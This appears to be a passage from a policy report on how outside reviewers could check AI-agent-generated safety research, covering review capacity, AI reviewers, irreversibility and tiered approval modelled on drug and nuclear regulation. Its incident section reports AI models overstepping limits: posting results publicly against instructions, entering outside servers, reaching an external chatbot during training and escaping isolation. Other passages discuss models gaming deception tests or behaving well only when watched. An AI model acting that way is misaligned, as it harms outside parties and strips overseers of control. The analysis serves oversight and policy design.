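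Review was even more limited elsewhere on GitHub, the code-sharing site. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. The people who took part were often directing an agent rather than assessing the code themselves. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by people with AI help also closed without an explicit review, and that developers with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

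It is less clear whether AI-written code takes more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Even if each review took no extra effort, the growth in volume would have overwhelmed the reviewers.

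### The price of producing and checking a result

An agent in Chen and colleagues' experiment cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960 and propose about 160 methods on average, or $6 per method. At that rate, an hour of a researcher's time costs as much as having agents propose 25 methods. These figures exclude the chips used to train the models, so the agents' true cost is higher.

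If an outside reviewer also costs $150 an hour and needs eight hours to examine a result, a review costs $1,200, which would pay for 300 hours of agent time. As agents get cheaper, a developer can produce more results for the same money, while the cost of a human review stays the same. Unless something else limits production, output will tend to grow until it exceeds review capacity.

### Hiring more reviewers

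If each review takes one working day, the outside reviewers in the running example are a team of eight. Examining all 200 results would take 40 people, or about 45 to keep the workload at 90% of capacity so that waits stay short. This would cost around $14 million a year in reviewers' time, which a frontier developer could afford.

Growth is a bigger obstacle than the initial cost. If the agents' output rose by a factor of 3.1 in a little over a year, as pull requests did at the company He and colleagues studied, they would produce 620 results a week and the review body would need about 138 people. If it stayed at eight people, coverage would fall to 6.5%. The company increased its pool of reviewers by only half in that time, even though it could ask existing staff to do more reviewing.

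An outside body has to find people with the right skills who don't work for the developer. Bodkin and colleagues note that few organisations have deep expertise in checking frontier AI, and they expect embedded auditors to need training similar to that of new technical staff. Current reviewers are best able to provide that training, so review capacity may fall before it rises. Hiring is still worthwhile, since each extra reviewer in the example would find another 0.15 serious errors a week. But with hiring alone, the number of reviewers would have to grow as fast as the number of agents.

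### Using AI to review first

AI reviewers can grow that fast. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues tested them on 1,000 pull requests from public projects that had each introduced a known bug. The best system, running on Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for the best model from five months earlier. Each review by that system cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. At that price, reviewing all 200 weekly results in the running example would cost about $600.

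The best AI reviewer found 64.2% of the bugs that had got past human reviewers. People and AI together found 82.1% of all the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone, but this comparison means little because Yang and colleagues fixed the 50% in advance by taking half of the bugs from review comments and half from problems that surfaced later.

AI reviewers will probably do worse on safety research. On 800 pull requests from one company's private code, their performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines. They also did worse on larger changes and on changes that mixed several file types. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and the best one ran code in fewer than 10% of its steps. They were sometimes misled by the description of a change. A safety result with a persuasive report and a flawed test setup would combine several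 of these difficulties.

AI review shortens the human queue only if it raises few enough false alarms. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 6 of the 10 flawed results in the running example and 10% of the 190 sound ones. People then have 25 flagged results to examine. If they confirm every real error, they catch 6 a week instead of 1.2, and have time to check another 15 results chosen at random from those the AI reviewer cleared. But if it wrongly flags more than about 18% of sound results, the human reviewers get more than the 40 they can examine each week, and a backlog starts to grow again. Yang and colleagues measured how many known bugs the systems found, but not how often their other comments were wrong, so we can't tell from their results whether a real system would stay below that threshold.

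Experience with AI-assisted code review is mixed so far. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems, but the developers didn't find more of the serious ones, and the reviews saved them no time. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of the developers surveyed said they check whether AI comments are valid, which is also review work. The same study found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty caused by high volume. But its correlations can't show cause and effect, and its interviews suggested that teams adopt AI review because they are already overwhelmed.

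A developer can also run the outside body's AI reviewer before submitting anything. This is good for the research, because agents can fix the errors it finds. But the remaining errors will mostly be ones that this reviewer misses, so running it again will catch few of them. The outside body should therefore use different models from the developer's where it can, and measure their catch rate on results that have already been through the developer's checks.

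### Limiting submissions

A review body that can examine 40 results a week could accept only 36 of the developer's 200. Each of those 36 would get a full review after a short wait. But unless the developer were barred from using results it hadn't submitted, the other 164 would go into use with no outside review.

Agents often produce many results for every one that matters, so a limit on submissions may exclude fewer important results than it appears to. Of Chen and colleagues' roughly 1,600 methods, ten were winners. Reviewers could examine those ten, each submitted with a record of all the attempts behind it, without reviewing every failed method.

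A limit also gives the developer a reason to check its work before using one of its 36 places. With agents at $4 an hour, it could have several of them independently repeat an experiment for less than the cost of an hour of human review. If this lowered the share of submissions with serious errors from 5% to 2%, the developer would submit about 0.7 flawed results a week, and reviewers with the usual catch rate would pass about 0.3. The catch rate might fall, though, because the remaining errors are likely to be harder to catch.

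A developer could get around a limit on submissions by bundling several findings into one report. Yang and colleagues' data on larger changes suggest that the reviewer would be more likely to miss a problem in any one finding. Limiting hours of review instead would help, because a developer that bundled ten findings would use up ten findings' worth of time. The reviewers could estimate the hours when a submission arrives.

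### Slowing research to the pace of review

The developer could instead have its agents produce fewer results. Compared with default approval, it would lose about 150 sound results a week. It would lose much less compared with a strict gate that it actually obeys, because the gate already limits it to about 39 new results a week and the rest join a queue that reviewers will never clear. Producing those extra results uses computing power, but it gives the developer a wider choice of what to submit and some informal lessons from unreviewed work.

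Bodkin and colleagues describe several recent proposals for pacing AI development. Some would stop it at set levels of capability, while others would cap the computing power for capabilities research or require a delay before a new model may do AI research. None makes further work depend on people understanding what they have already built.

A limit on the number of results awaiting review would tie the pace of research to the pace of review. By Little's law, the average number of results in a queue over the long run equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they spend there. If reviewers handle 40 results a week and no result should wait more than about two weeks, the queue can hold 80. Once it reaches 80, agents start no new projects until it shrinks, and spend their time on replication, better documentation or answering reviewers' questions. Unlike a fixed weekly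 limit, this rule adjusts automatically when reviewers are ill or a batch of results is unusually hard to review.

The rule would put reviewers under a lot of pressure, since everyone at the developer would know whose queue was holding up the research. Reviewers could relieve it by reading less carefully, as the growth in approvals without comment at He and colleagues' company suggests. The review body would have to keep measuring its catch rate with planted errors and lower the queue limit when the rate fell, even if the queue was short.

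## Deciding which results need approval first: can the use be undone?

Outside reviewers who can examine 40 out of 200 results have to decide which ones the developer must not use until the review is finished. They could start by asking what would happen if a result were found to be wrong a few months after it was used. A developer that had switched to a worse way of scoring a test could switch back, but it couldn't take back a dangerous model it had published. Prior approval makes most sense when using a flawed result would do harm that can't be undone. A retrospective audit is usually enough when the developer can put things right.

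This test is based on two older ideas from economics, the value of waiting before an irreversible choice and the limits of penalties.

### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop a piece of land when nobody yet knows what the consequences will be. Suppose that building now would bring a benefit of 10 this year. From next year the building will be worth 50 if the land turns out to be unimportant, which is 80% likely, and will cost 100 if the land turns out to matter. On average, building now is worth

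10 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 30.

If the owner would learn nothing by waiting a year, building now is better, because waiting gives up the first 10 and leaves an expected 20. If a survey will settle the question during that year, waiting is better, because the owner can wait for the result and build only if it is good, which is worth 0.8 × 50, or 40. Economists call the extra 20 that the survey adds to the value of waiting the *quasi-option value*.

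Irreversible choices can still be right. If building brought 25 this year instead of 10, building now would be worth 45 and the owner shouldn't wait. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that the original model never ruled out irreversible choices. The owner should wait if the benefit lost by waiting is smaller than the expected loss that waiting avoids.

The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for this argument: the outcome is uncertain, the choice is irreversible, and the decision-maker can learn more by delaying. Under prior approval, the decision-maker learns from the reviewer, so a delay that ends in default approval gains nothing.

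### Why penalties afterwards may not be enough

A government could instead let developers use any result and make them pay for any harm that results. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares such liability with safety rules that apply in advance. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

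His mathematical treatment, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows how the incentive weakens. If a company could do harm *H*, has assets *y* and would face a suit with probability *q*, it takes as much care as if the harm were only

*q* × min(*H*, *y*).

For example, a company with $20 billion in assets and a 50% chance of being sued would treat a $100 billion disaster as a $10 billion one. A safety rule doesn't depend on the company's assets or the odds of a lawsuit. But the regulator in the model can't see each company's circumstances, so it sets a single standard that is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Shavell finds that a modest standard combined with liability usually works better than either alone, unless the incentive from liability is too weak to add anything.

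In the running example, a random audit finds 12% of serious errors. If the penalty equals the harm, the developer can expect to pay for only 12% of the harm its flawed results cause. A penalty of about eight times the harm would correct for this, but no company could afford that penalty for a large enough catastrophe. For smaller errors, it makes sense to let the developer decide and have outsiders audit afterwards, because the developer knows its own experiments better than they do.

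Shavell's reasoning and the irreversibility test sometimes lead to different conclusions. Wasted computing time can't be recovered, but the developer bears that loss itself and so has good reason to avoid it. The case for prior approval is strongest when the harm is permanent, falls on other people and is more than the developer could pay for.

### Comparing a gate with a full audit

Suppose the same reviewers could examine a result either before or after the developer uses it, with the same chance of noticing an error. Let:

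- *p* be the chance that the result is seriously wrong;
- *d* be the chance that reviewers notice if it is;
- *h* be the reversible harm per week, which stops when the developer withdraws the result;
- *L* be the exposure window in weeks;
- *I* be the irreversible harm, which remains after withdrawal;
- *c* be the cost of delaying the result by a week;
- *w* be the wait in weeks.

A gate costs *cw* in delay. An audit avoids the delay, but by the time reviewers notice an error and the developer withdraws the result, the error has done harm of *hL* + *I*. The chance that a result is wrong and reviewers notice is *pd*. An error that they miss does the same harm under both arrangements, so it drops out of the comparison. The gate is therefore worth its delay when

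*p* × *d* × (*hL* + *I*) > *cw*.

Arrow and Fisher's owner makes the same comparison, except that a survey settles the question for certain while reviewers notice only some errors.

Take *p* = 0.05, *d* = 0.6, *h* = 2, *L* = 8, *c* = 1 and *w* = 2. The delay costs 2. The reversible harm comes to 16, and a 3% chance of preventing it is worth only 0.48, so a gate would be a poor choice for a fully reversible use. It pays only if *I* exceeds 2/0.03 − 16, or about 51. One unit is the cost of a week's delay, so the irreversible harm has to be about as bad as holding back a sound result for a year. (Delaying a flawed result isn't really a cost, and leaving it out would lower the threshold to about 47.)

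*I* is an average over everything that might happen if the result is wrong, so a 1% chance of irreversible harm of 5,100 counts as much as a harm of 51 that is certain to happen.

| Change to the example | *I* must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 51 |
| The wait falls to one week | 17 |
| The wait rises to ten weeks | 317 |
| Reviewers catch 30% of errors instead of 60% | 117 |
| The exposure window under the audit is 20 weeks | 27 |

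A less capable reviewer makes a gate harder to justify, because the reviewer catches fewer errors while sound results wait just as long. A backlog makes it even harder to justify. In the running example, the wait reaches 40 weeks after ten weeks, which would put the threshold over 1,300.

These thresholds assume that the audit examines every result. If it examines only a share *k*, some errors that a gate would have caught stay in use until they come to light in another way or the result becomes obsolete. Call that time *T*. The exposure window in the formula then becomes the average

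*kL* + (1 − *k*)*T*.

With 20% coverage and a *T* of 26 weeks, this average is 22.4 weeks, so *I* has to exceed only about 22. If *T* is 40 weeks or more, the gate is worthwhile even when all the harm is reversible.

The calculation that makes partial audits look very weak assumes that reviewers have time to spare. If they have to skip another result to examine this one before use, the skipped result loses its chance of being audited. For a team that can do 40 reviews a week under either arrangement, it's fairer to compare doing the same reviews earlier with doing them later, and the original formula applies to that comparison.

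### What the developer can restore

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that irreversibility is poorly defined, because time runs in one direction and any loss is in a sense permanent. The formula only has to distinguish harm that stops when the developer withdraws the result from harm that doesn't. The cost of repairs belongs in *I*, because finding the error doesn't recover it. Most uses of a result involve both kinds of harm.

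| Use of the flawed result | What the developer can restore | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Shelving a research direction | The project, from its saved code and data | The time lost |
| Changing a monitor | The old monitor, within minutes | Damage from misbehaviour that the new one missed |
| A training run with saved checkpoints | The model as it was before the error | Computing time, and anything the model did outside the company |
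| Internal use | Earlier access limits and most internal files | Leaked data and changes to other people's systems |
| Training a successor on the model's output | A successor retrained without that output | Decisions and research that already relied on the flawed successor |
| Public release | Control over the company's own service | What users have already done, learned or copied |
| Release of weights | Its own download page | Copies that other people hold |

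**Shelving a research direction.** Suppose a team abandoned an idea because of an unjustified negative finding, like the one in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. The team could return to the idea later, so *I* would be small. But nobody runs experiments on an abandoned idea, so the error could last for years. Bowkis and colleagues list choosing research directions among the tasks that people judge badly. Reviewers could include negative findings in the audit sample instead of delaying every one for approval, and the team could set a date to reconsider the idea.

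A monitor is a program that watches AI agents for misbehaviour. Suppose a developer switches to a cheaper monitor because of a flawed finding, and each week this creates a 1% chance of missing an incident that does irreversible harm of 1,000. Over eight weeks, the expected irreversible harm is about 77, so a gate is worthwhile. If an audit could restore the old monitor within two weeks, the expected harm would be about 20 and a gate wouldn't be worthwhile. A fast audit can therefore replace a gate when the irreversible harm could happen at any time, but not when it happens on first use. The developer could also run both monitors together for a while, which would reduce the risk without delaying the new one.

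Training can be undone if the developer keeps checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If the developer finds that the invented training method doesn't work, it can go back to the last checkpoint saved before the new data was introduced. *V and V takes on pacing the frontier*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests ways to make this easier, such as splitting a run into phases to catch problems earlier, or trying changes in LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that are quick to remove. If going back were as bad as a ten-week delay, *I* would be 10, well below the threshold.

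Bodkin and colleagues are less optimistic, because a flaw that has reached a trained model may be impossible to detect as well as expensive to remove. Returning to an earlier checkpoint also doesn't make the tests reliable again. Anthropic acknowledges on its alignment blog that trial and error against the same set of tests creates selection pressure that undermines them. A developer that returned to a checkpoint ten times, until the model passed its deception test, might have selected a model that is good at passing the test.

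Internal uses of a model differ widely in how much lasting damage they can do. Ten researchers questioning a model in a sealed environment can do little, while thousands of agents that can edit the company's code and reach the internet can do nearly as much as a publicly released model. A rule that treats all internal use alike will be too strict for the small trial or too lax for the large deployment.

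**Training a successor.** In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents helps produce the evidence that the next one is safe. If agents invent a flawed measure of alignment, the flaw spreads to all later research that uses the measure as a target. Deleting the model that made the mistake doesn't remove what its successors learned from it. Anthropic has recently produced a new internal model about every six weeks. At that pace, a flawed model could help train its successor before an audit with an eight-week exposure window led to its withdrawal. The developer could still retrain from clean data if it had recorded which model produced what, but it might no longer have a model it trusted to help. Prior approval is therefore much easier to justify for training a successor than for an ordinary training run.

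A public release starts to have irreversible effects almost at once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a small example involving a method rather than a model. During an internal evaluation, one of the company's models posted a new training technique on a public website, although its instructions were to share results only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition cited it. One of those came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing. The technique was useful, so this did no obvious harm, but closing the post didn't stop people using the idea, and a dangerous method would have spread just as easily.

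Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep, change and share them. Even with only a 0.5% chance of a serious error in the supporting evidence, a gate with a two-week wait would be worthwhile for any irreversible harm above about 650, which is a low threshold for a highly capable model. An exception is a small model that can do nothing existing public models can't, because releasing its weights adds little to the harm people could already do.

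### Can developers learn safely from failures in use?

Arguments about irreversible harm depend on whether developers would discover a mistake in time to correct it. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research lacks safe feedback that would reveal mistakes this early.

They contrast alignment research with capabilities research, where a team can train a model, measure its score and quickly see whether a change helped. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a powerful model would do something terrible if it had the chance, and giving it that chance isn't safe. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models. Someone has to judge how much these reveal about the model the company will deploy, and people may be consistently wrong about that.

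Other fields have recovered from bad judgement by testing their ideas. Physicists long believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and abandoned this idea after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Testing corrects mistakes less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. Since the first sign of a mistake in alignment might be a catastrophe, Bowkis and colleagues conclude that researchers can't count on repeated attempts and need methods that make agents reliable the first time.

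If this is right, an audit of the evidence for deploying a very powerful model would come too late. But the argument also weakens the case for prior approval, because reviewers would be judging the same substitutes. Waiting helps only if it produces information, and another month with an unreliable honesty test may produce very little. The reviewer may have to refuse approval because the possible harm is so large.

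The argument is mainly about future models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write down their intentions or act in obviously deceptive ways. In August 2026, Anthropic argued that it is comparatively safe to automate alignment work that an objective benchmark can score, because the result doesn't depend on fallible human judgement. That is true of the score, but someone still has to judge whether a high score means that the model is safe.

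For most of the 2010s, many people in AI thought they might have to get alignment right on the first try, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Some researchers now think the problem is mostly solved. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic writes that early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception and that the company fixed most of this before release. He had been nervous enough to write an internal memo about it, which he says aged badly. The developers corrected a serious problem in time, at least as far as they could tell from their tests, but Leike calls automated auditing, their best overall measure of alignment, very imperfect.

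OpenAI's account from July 2026 is stronger evidence that use can provide feedback. The company gave a limited group of staff monitored access to a model built to work by itself for long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, partly because those tests were for models that worked on shorter tasks. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it.

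OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards. The account gives no catch rate, the replays couldn't reproduce events exactly, and OpenAI was judging its own work. Even so, the company found and fixed problems that a reviewer relying on the earlier tests would have let through.

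Fisher and Hanemann's paper helps reconcile the two positions. If people can learn about an irreversible project only by starting it, the case for doing some of it becomes stronger. An oil company may not know how much oil lies off the California coast until it drills, but it can drill an exploratory well before it builds a whole field. Fisher and Hanemann therefore ask whether the information can be obtained another way, and how much development it takes to get it. They think uncertainty about environmental damage usually calls for separate research rather than going ahead with the project.

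Longer tests in a sealed environment might have revealed some of the failures that OpenAI found in use. For failures that such tests would miss, the developer may learn nearly as much from a small trial as from giving the whole company access. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, treats a pilot as a way to learn while keeping the later choice open. Drawing on earlier work, it cautions that a staged decision preserves a real option only if the possible losses are bounded and the organisation has a genuine choice to make later. An outside reviewer could, for example, approve a model for 20 users for four weeks, with full logs and a new decision at the end.

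A pilot like this works for failures that show up early and do limited damage. Reviewers would learn little from it about a model that behaved well because it could tell that people were watching. In one of OpenAI's cases, the model openly told its user what it was doing, so that case doesn't show whether limited use would expose a model that was trying to hide its actions.

### Harm before deployment

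Limited use and testing are safe ways to learn only if the model can't do lasting damage in the meantime. Several incidents in 2026 happened during tests or training.

In July, OpenAI models under evaluation entered the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* also reports that OpenAI agents accessed non-public files through an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency. OpenAI also disclosed 53 cases in which images from ChatGPT users had ended up on image-hosting sites. Deleting an image there doesn't delete copies people have made.

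On 20 September, a research model contacted an outside chatbot during a training run. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. The alert came sooner than any audit of research results could have, but the model had already reached an outside system. The developer could restore a checkpoint afterwards, but it couldn't take back anything the model had sent.

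Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios article, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That number includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents had caused no real-world harm, according to Tom's Hardware. Companies can conduct hundreds of thousands of model runs, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large total, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. The number of outside victims is unclear, but by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

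These reports show that a rule triggered only by public release can come too late. Bodkin and colleagues make the same objection to laws that take effect at deployment, since developers use their most capable models internally first. The reports don't show that prior approval of research would have prevented the incidents, because none of them attributes an incident to a mistaken safety result.

Developers can lower *I* by cutting models off from outside systems, but this depends on the isolation working. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the improvements OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough. Before resuming training on 1 October, the company blocked internet access, had teams of agents try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research had separately reported weaknesses in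 OpenAI's internal systems, and said in October that they hadn't verified the company's fixes.

Every experiment inside a training environment counts as reversible only because of the finding that the environment is sealed. That finding may look like routine engineering, and the developer can easily repair the environment if the finding is wrong. But if 20 training runs depend on it and a leak would do irreversible harm of 5 in each, the total is 100, about twice the threshold for prior approval, even though each run alone is well below the threshold.

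## Sending only decision-critical results to prior approval

Most of the 200 weekly results in the running example don't need prior approval, and requiring it for all of them would create a backlog that never clears. *Tiered routing* sorts results by how consequential they are. Reviewers must approve top-tier results before the developer uses them, and check the rest more lightly. This works only if the developer sorts the results correctly, so the sorting needs review too.

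### Starting from the decisions

Staff can't easily guess how important a new finding will become. They usually do know which large decisions are coming up, and there are far fewer decisions than results. The procedure therefore starts with the decisions:

1. The developer lists the training and deployment decisions it expects to make in the next two months, with a date and a responsible team for each.
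2. The team names the results that each decision relies on, and asks whether it would decide differently if a given result were wrong.
3. It assigns each result to a tier, based on that answer and on whether the developer could undo the use.
4. Outside reviewers examine every top-tier result before the developer uses it.
5. They audit a random sample of the others.
6. If anyone wants to use a result for something new, the team assigns its tier again.

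Published safety policies can supply part of the list of decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine of these companies define capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The thresholds are based on what models can do, so a company still has to work out which research each decision relies on.

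A result close to a threshold is an obvious candidate for the top tier. Outside assessors who repeat a developer's tests already tend to choose results that are surprising, safety-critical or near a decision threshold, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that completes 50% of a set of research tasks. An error of five points could change the decision for a model that scores 47%, but not for one that scores 12%. The same test can therefore produce a decision-critical result for one model but not for another.

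The team also has to trace what each result relies on. For the invented training method, the decision to use the new data in a large run relies on the reported fall in deception. That finding relies on the deception test and the assumption that small models are a good guide to large ones. If the team stops tracing at the finding, nobody will think to review the test.

### Three tiers

The scheme below is an illustration. A real review body would have to set its own boundaries and deadlines.

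| Tier | Which results | Outside review | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval | A decision depends on the result, and the developer couldn't undo the harm if it were wrong | Before use | A finding that a lie detector works, cited in the safety case for releasing a model's weights |
| 2. Notice | A decision depends on the result, but the developer could put things right | Reviewers have three working days to move it to tier 1; after that, the developer may use it and reviewers may audit it | The invented training method, used in a run with saved checkpoints |
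| 3. Register | No training or deployment decision depends on the result | Random audit only | A comparison of two wordings for a test question, used to plan the next experiment |

If reviewers don't respond to a tier 2 notice, the developer can go ahead, but the register should say "notice given" rather than "approved".

Tiers apply to uses of a result, so a result can move up a tier when it is used for something new. The invented method starts in tier 3 while the team is only testing it on small models. It moves to tier 2 when the team wants to add the data to a large training run. If the company later cites the fall in deception as a reason to release the model's weights, that use is in tier 1 and needs approval. To enforce this, the register should list each result's permitted uses, and the software that blocks unapproved results should also block unlisted uses.

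### How drug makers and nuclear plants sort changes

US regulators already use tiers for changes to approved drugs. *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application), in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the categories. If a manufacturing change, such as a new sterilisation method, has a substantial potential to harm the drug's quality, the company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling the changed product. If the potential is moderate, the company must usually notify the FDA at least 30 days before distribution. If it is minimal, as when the company removes an ingredient that affects only the colour, an annual report is enough.

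The company picks the category, but during those 30 days the FDA can decide that the change needs prior approval. After 30 days, the company may start distributing the product even if the FDA is still reviewing the change. If the FDA later rejects the change, it can order the company to stop. The company also has to assess the effects of every manufacturing change before distributing the product, even one in the lowest category.

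The rule is more lenient about some changes that add protection. For example, a company can add a quality test or strengthen a warning as soon as the FDA has received its notice. Similarly, a developer could immediately use a finding to add a second monitor, but would need approval to use the same finding to remove one.

Nuclear plant operators have more freedom. *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59) lets an operator change its plant without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) unless the change affects the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria. Most of the criteria cover changes that would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident or malfunction, or make a new kind possible. The operator applies the criteria itself, keeps a written evaluation of why it didn't need approval, and sends the NRC a summary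 at least every 24 months.

Under one of the criteria, an operator generally needs approval to depart from the method of evaluation in its safety analysis, unless the new method gives conservative or essentially the same results, or the NRC has already approved it for that purpose. A review body for AI research could similarly assign to tier 1 any result that changes how the developer scores later results, since even a change that looks technical affects every decision that uses the scores.

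Most of the sorting happens in a quick initial screening. Operators carry out about 475 screenings per reactor unit each year but only about five full evaluations, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). If a screening wrongly rules out a full evaluation, nobody applies the eight criteria.

### What routing changes in the running example

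Suppose that 20 of the 200 weekly results belong in tier 1, and that one of those 20 and 9 of the other 180 are seriously wrong. Reviewers can still examine 40 results a week and catch 60% of the serious errors in those they examine.

Under a random audit, reviewers examine a fifth of the critical results and catch 0.12 critical errors a week, which leaves 0.88. If they instead examine all 20 critical results before use, they catch 0.6 and leave 0.40. They also have time to examine 20 of the other 180 results. Those 20 contain one flawed result on average, so reviewers catch another 0.6 errors.

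| Errors per week | Random audit of 40 | Gate for 20, audit of 20 others | A quarter of critical results misrouted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical errors caught | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Critical errors left | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Other errors left | 7.92 | 8.40 | 8.27 |
| All errors left | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

Routing doesn't change the total number of errors caught, because reviewers examine the same number of results with the same catch rate, and 5% of the results in each group are flawed. But reviewers catch more of the errors in critical results, and they catch them before the results are used. In exchange, the developer has 0.48 more undetected errors among its less important results, and its sound results in tier 1 are delayed.

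That delay should be short because the gate takes only half of the reviewers' capacity. They can review tier 1 results first and do the audits in the remaining time, postponing some audits in a busy week.

Reviewers could also give up the audits and have two people examine each critical result. If either could veto it and they missed errors independently, they would catch 84% of critical errors and miss only 0.16 a week. But they would catch 0.84 errors a week in total instead of 1.2, because the two would often find the same error. They would also have no evidence about the other 180 results.

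In the last column of the table, the developer mistakenly puts 5 of the 20 critical results in a lower tier. Reviewers then gate 15 results and audit 25 of the other 185. The gate catches 0.45 critical errors and the audit only about 0.02 more, so about 0.53 remain. This is still much better than a random audit, so a developer can get most of the benefit from fairly crude sorting.

The calculation assumes that misrouted results are no more likely to contain critical errors than the others. If staff were more likely to put results they doubted in a lower tier, the misrouted quarter might contain half of the critical errors. About 0.66 would then remain.

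### Who assigns the tier?

The developer knows best how it plans to use a result, but it also gains the most if the result is put in a low tier. Outside reviewers don't have that incentive, but they would need to learn the developer's plans. If assigning a tier took 12 minutes per result, assigning tiers to all 200 results each week would take 40 hours, enough time for five full reviews.

An AI agent could assign tiers much faster, but people would have to trust its judgement about what matters. Bowkis and colleagues consider a related shortcut with the same drawback, in which an agent selects a few key papers for a safety assessment to make the evidence easier to combine.

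A reasonable compromise is to copy the drug rule. The developer would propose a tier and give a reason, and the reviewers could raise the tier. They would still need to check some of the tiers they hadn't challenged, as a failure at a nuclear plant shows.

Southern California Edison, which operated the San Onofre plant, decided that 10 CFR 50.59 allowed it to replace the steam generators in two reactors without a licence amendment, the NRC's form of prior approval. Of the 65 US plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced them under that rule since 1989, and only 6 replacements had followed an amendment. The company also told the NRC about its plan in 2006, three years before installation began.

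In 2009, NRC inspectors sampled 35 items at the plant, including the paperwork for one reactor's new steam generators. They concluded that none of the changes had needed a license amendment. In January 2012, a tube leaked in one of the other reactor's new steam generators, which had been installed about a year earlier. Inspections found that tubes had been rubbing against each other, and the company permanently closed both reactors in 2013. The NRC later blamed vibration caused by design changes, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*.

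NRC specialists reread the paperwork after the shutdown and found poorly supported conclusions, as well as changes of method that the company should have considered for screening but hadn't listed. A former deputy head of the NRC's regional office told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that the company should have sought an amendment and that the NRC wouldn't have approved the design. Other officials thought the company hadn't needed an amendment, and the acting head of reactor regulation said he couldn't tell because of possible gaps in the screening records. So we don't know whether prior approval would have prevented the failure.

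The inspectors had the right file in their sample but missed its shortcomings. One senior manager noted that their inspection was meant to check whether the company had followed the rule, not to find design flaws. Outside reviewers of AI research should also make clear whether they have checked a result's tier or the result itself. The NRC's *Continuing to Learn the Lessons of San Onofre* (2015) describes work on clearer guidance for the process and more training for the staff who review such changes.

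Checking a result's tier takes much less time than checking the result itself. Suppose reviewers pick 40 lower-tier results at random each week and spend 12 minutes on each, asking only what the developer uses it for. This takes eight hours, the same as one full review. If 5 of 185 results are misrouted, reviewers have about a 71% chance of drawing at least one of them in a given week, and about a 99% chance over four weeks. They should also work backwards from a few recent decisions, as in an audit, to find results that are missing from the register.

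Review staff also have to read the notices they receive. The Inspector General looked at 21 updates that operators had sent the NRC about their plants' safety documentation. NRC staff had reviewed only 5 within the required 90 days and had taken over a year on 9. Two of the managers responsible said the reviews were a low priority. If the same happened to tier 2 notices, tier 2 would be little different from tier 3, so the review body should publish the share of notices that its staff open before the deadline.

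### Many minor results behind one decision

The definition of a decision-critical result breaks down when a decision rests on many results and could survive the loss of any one.

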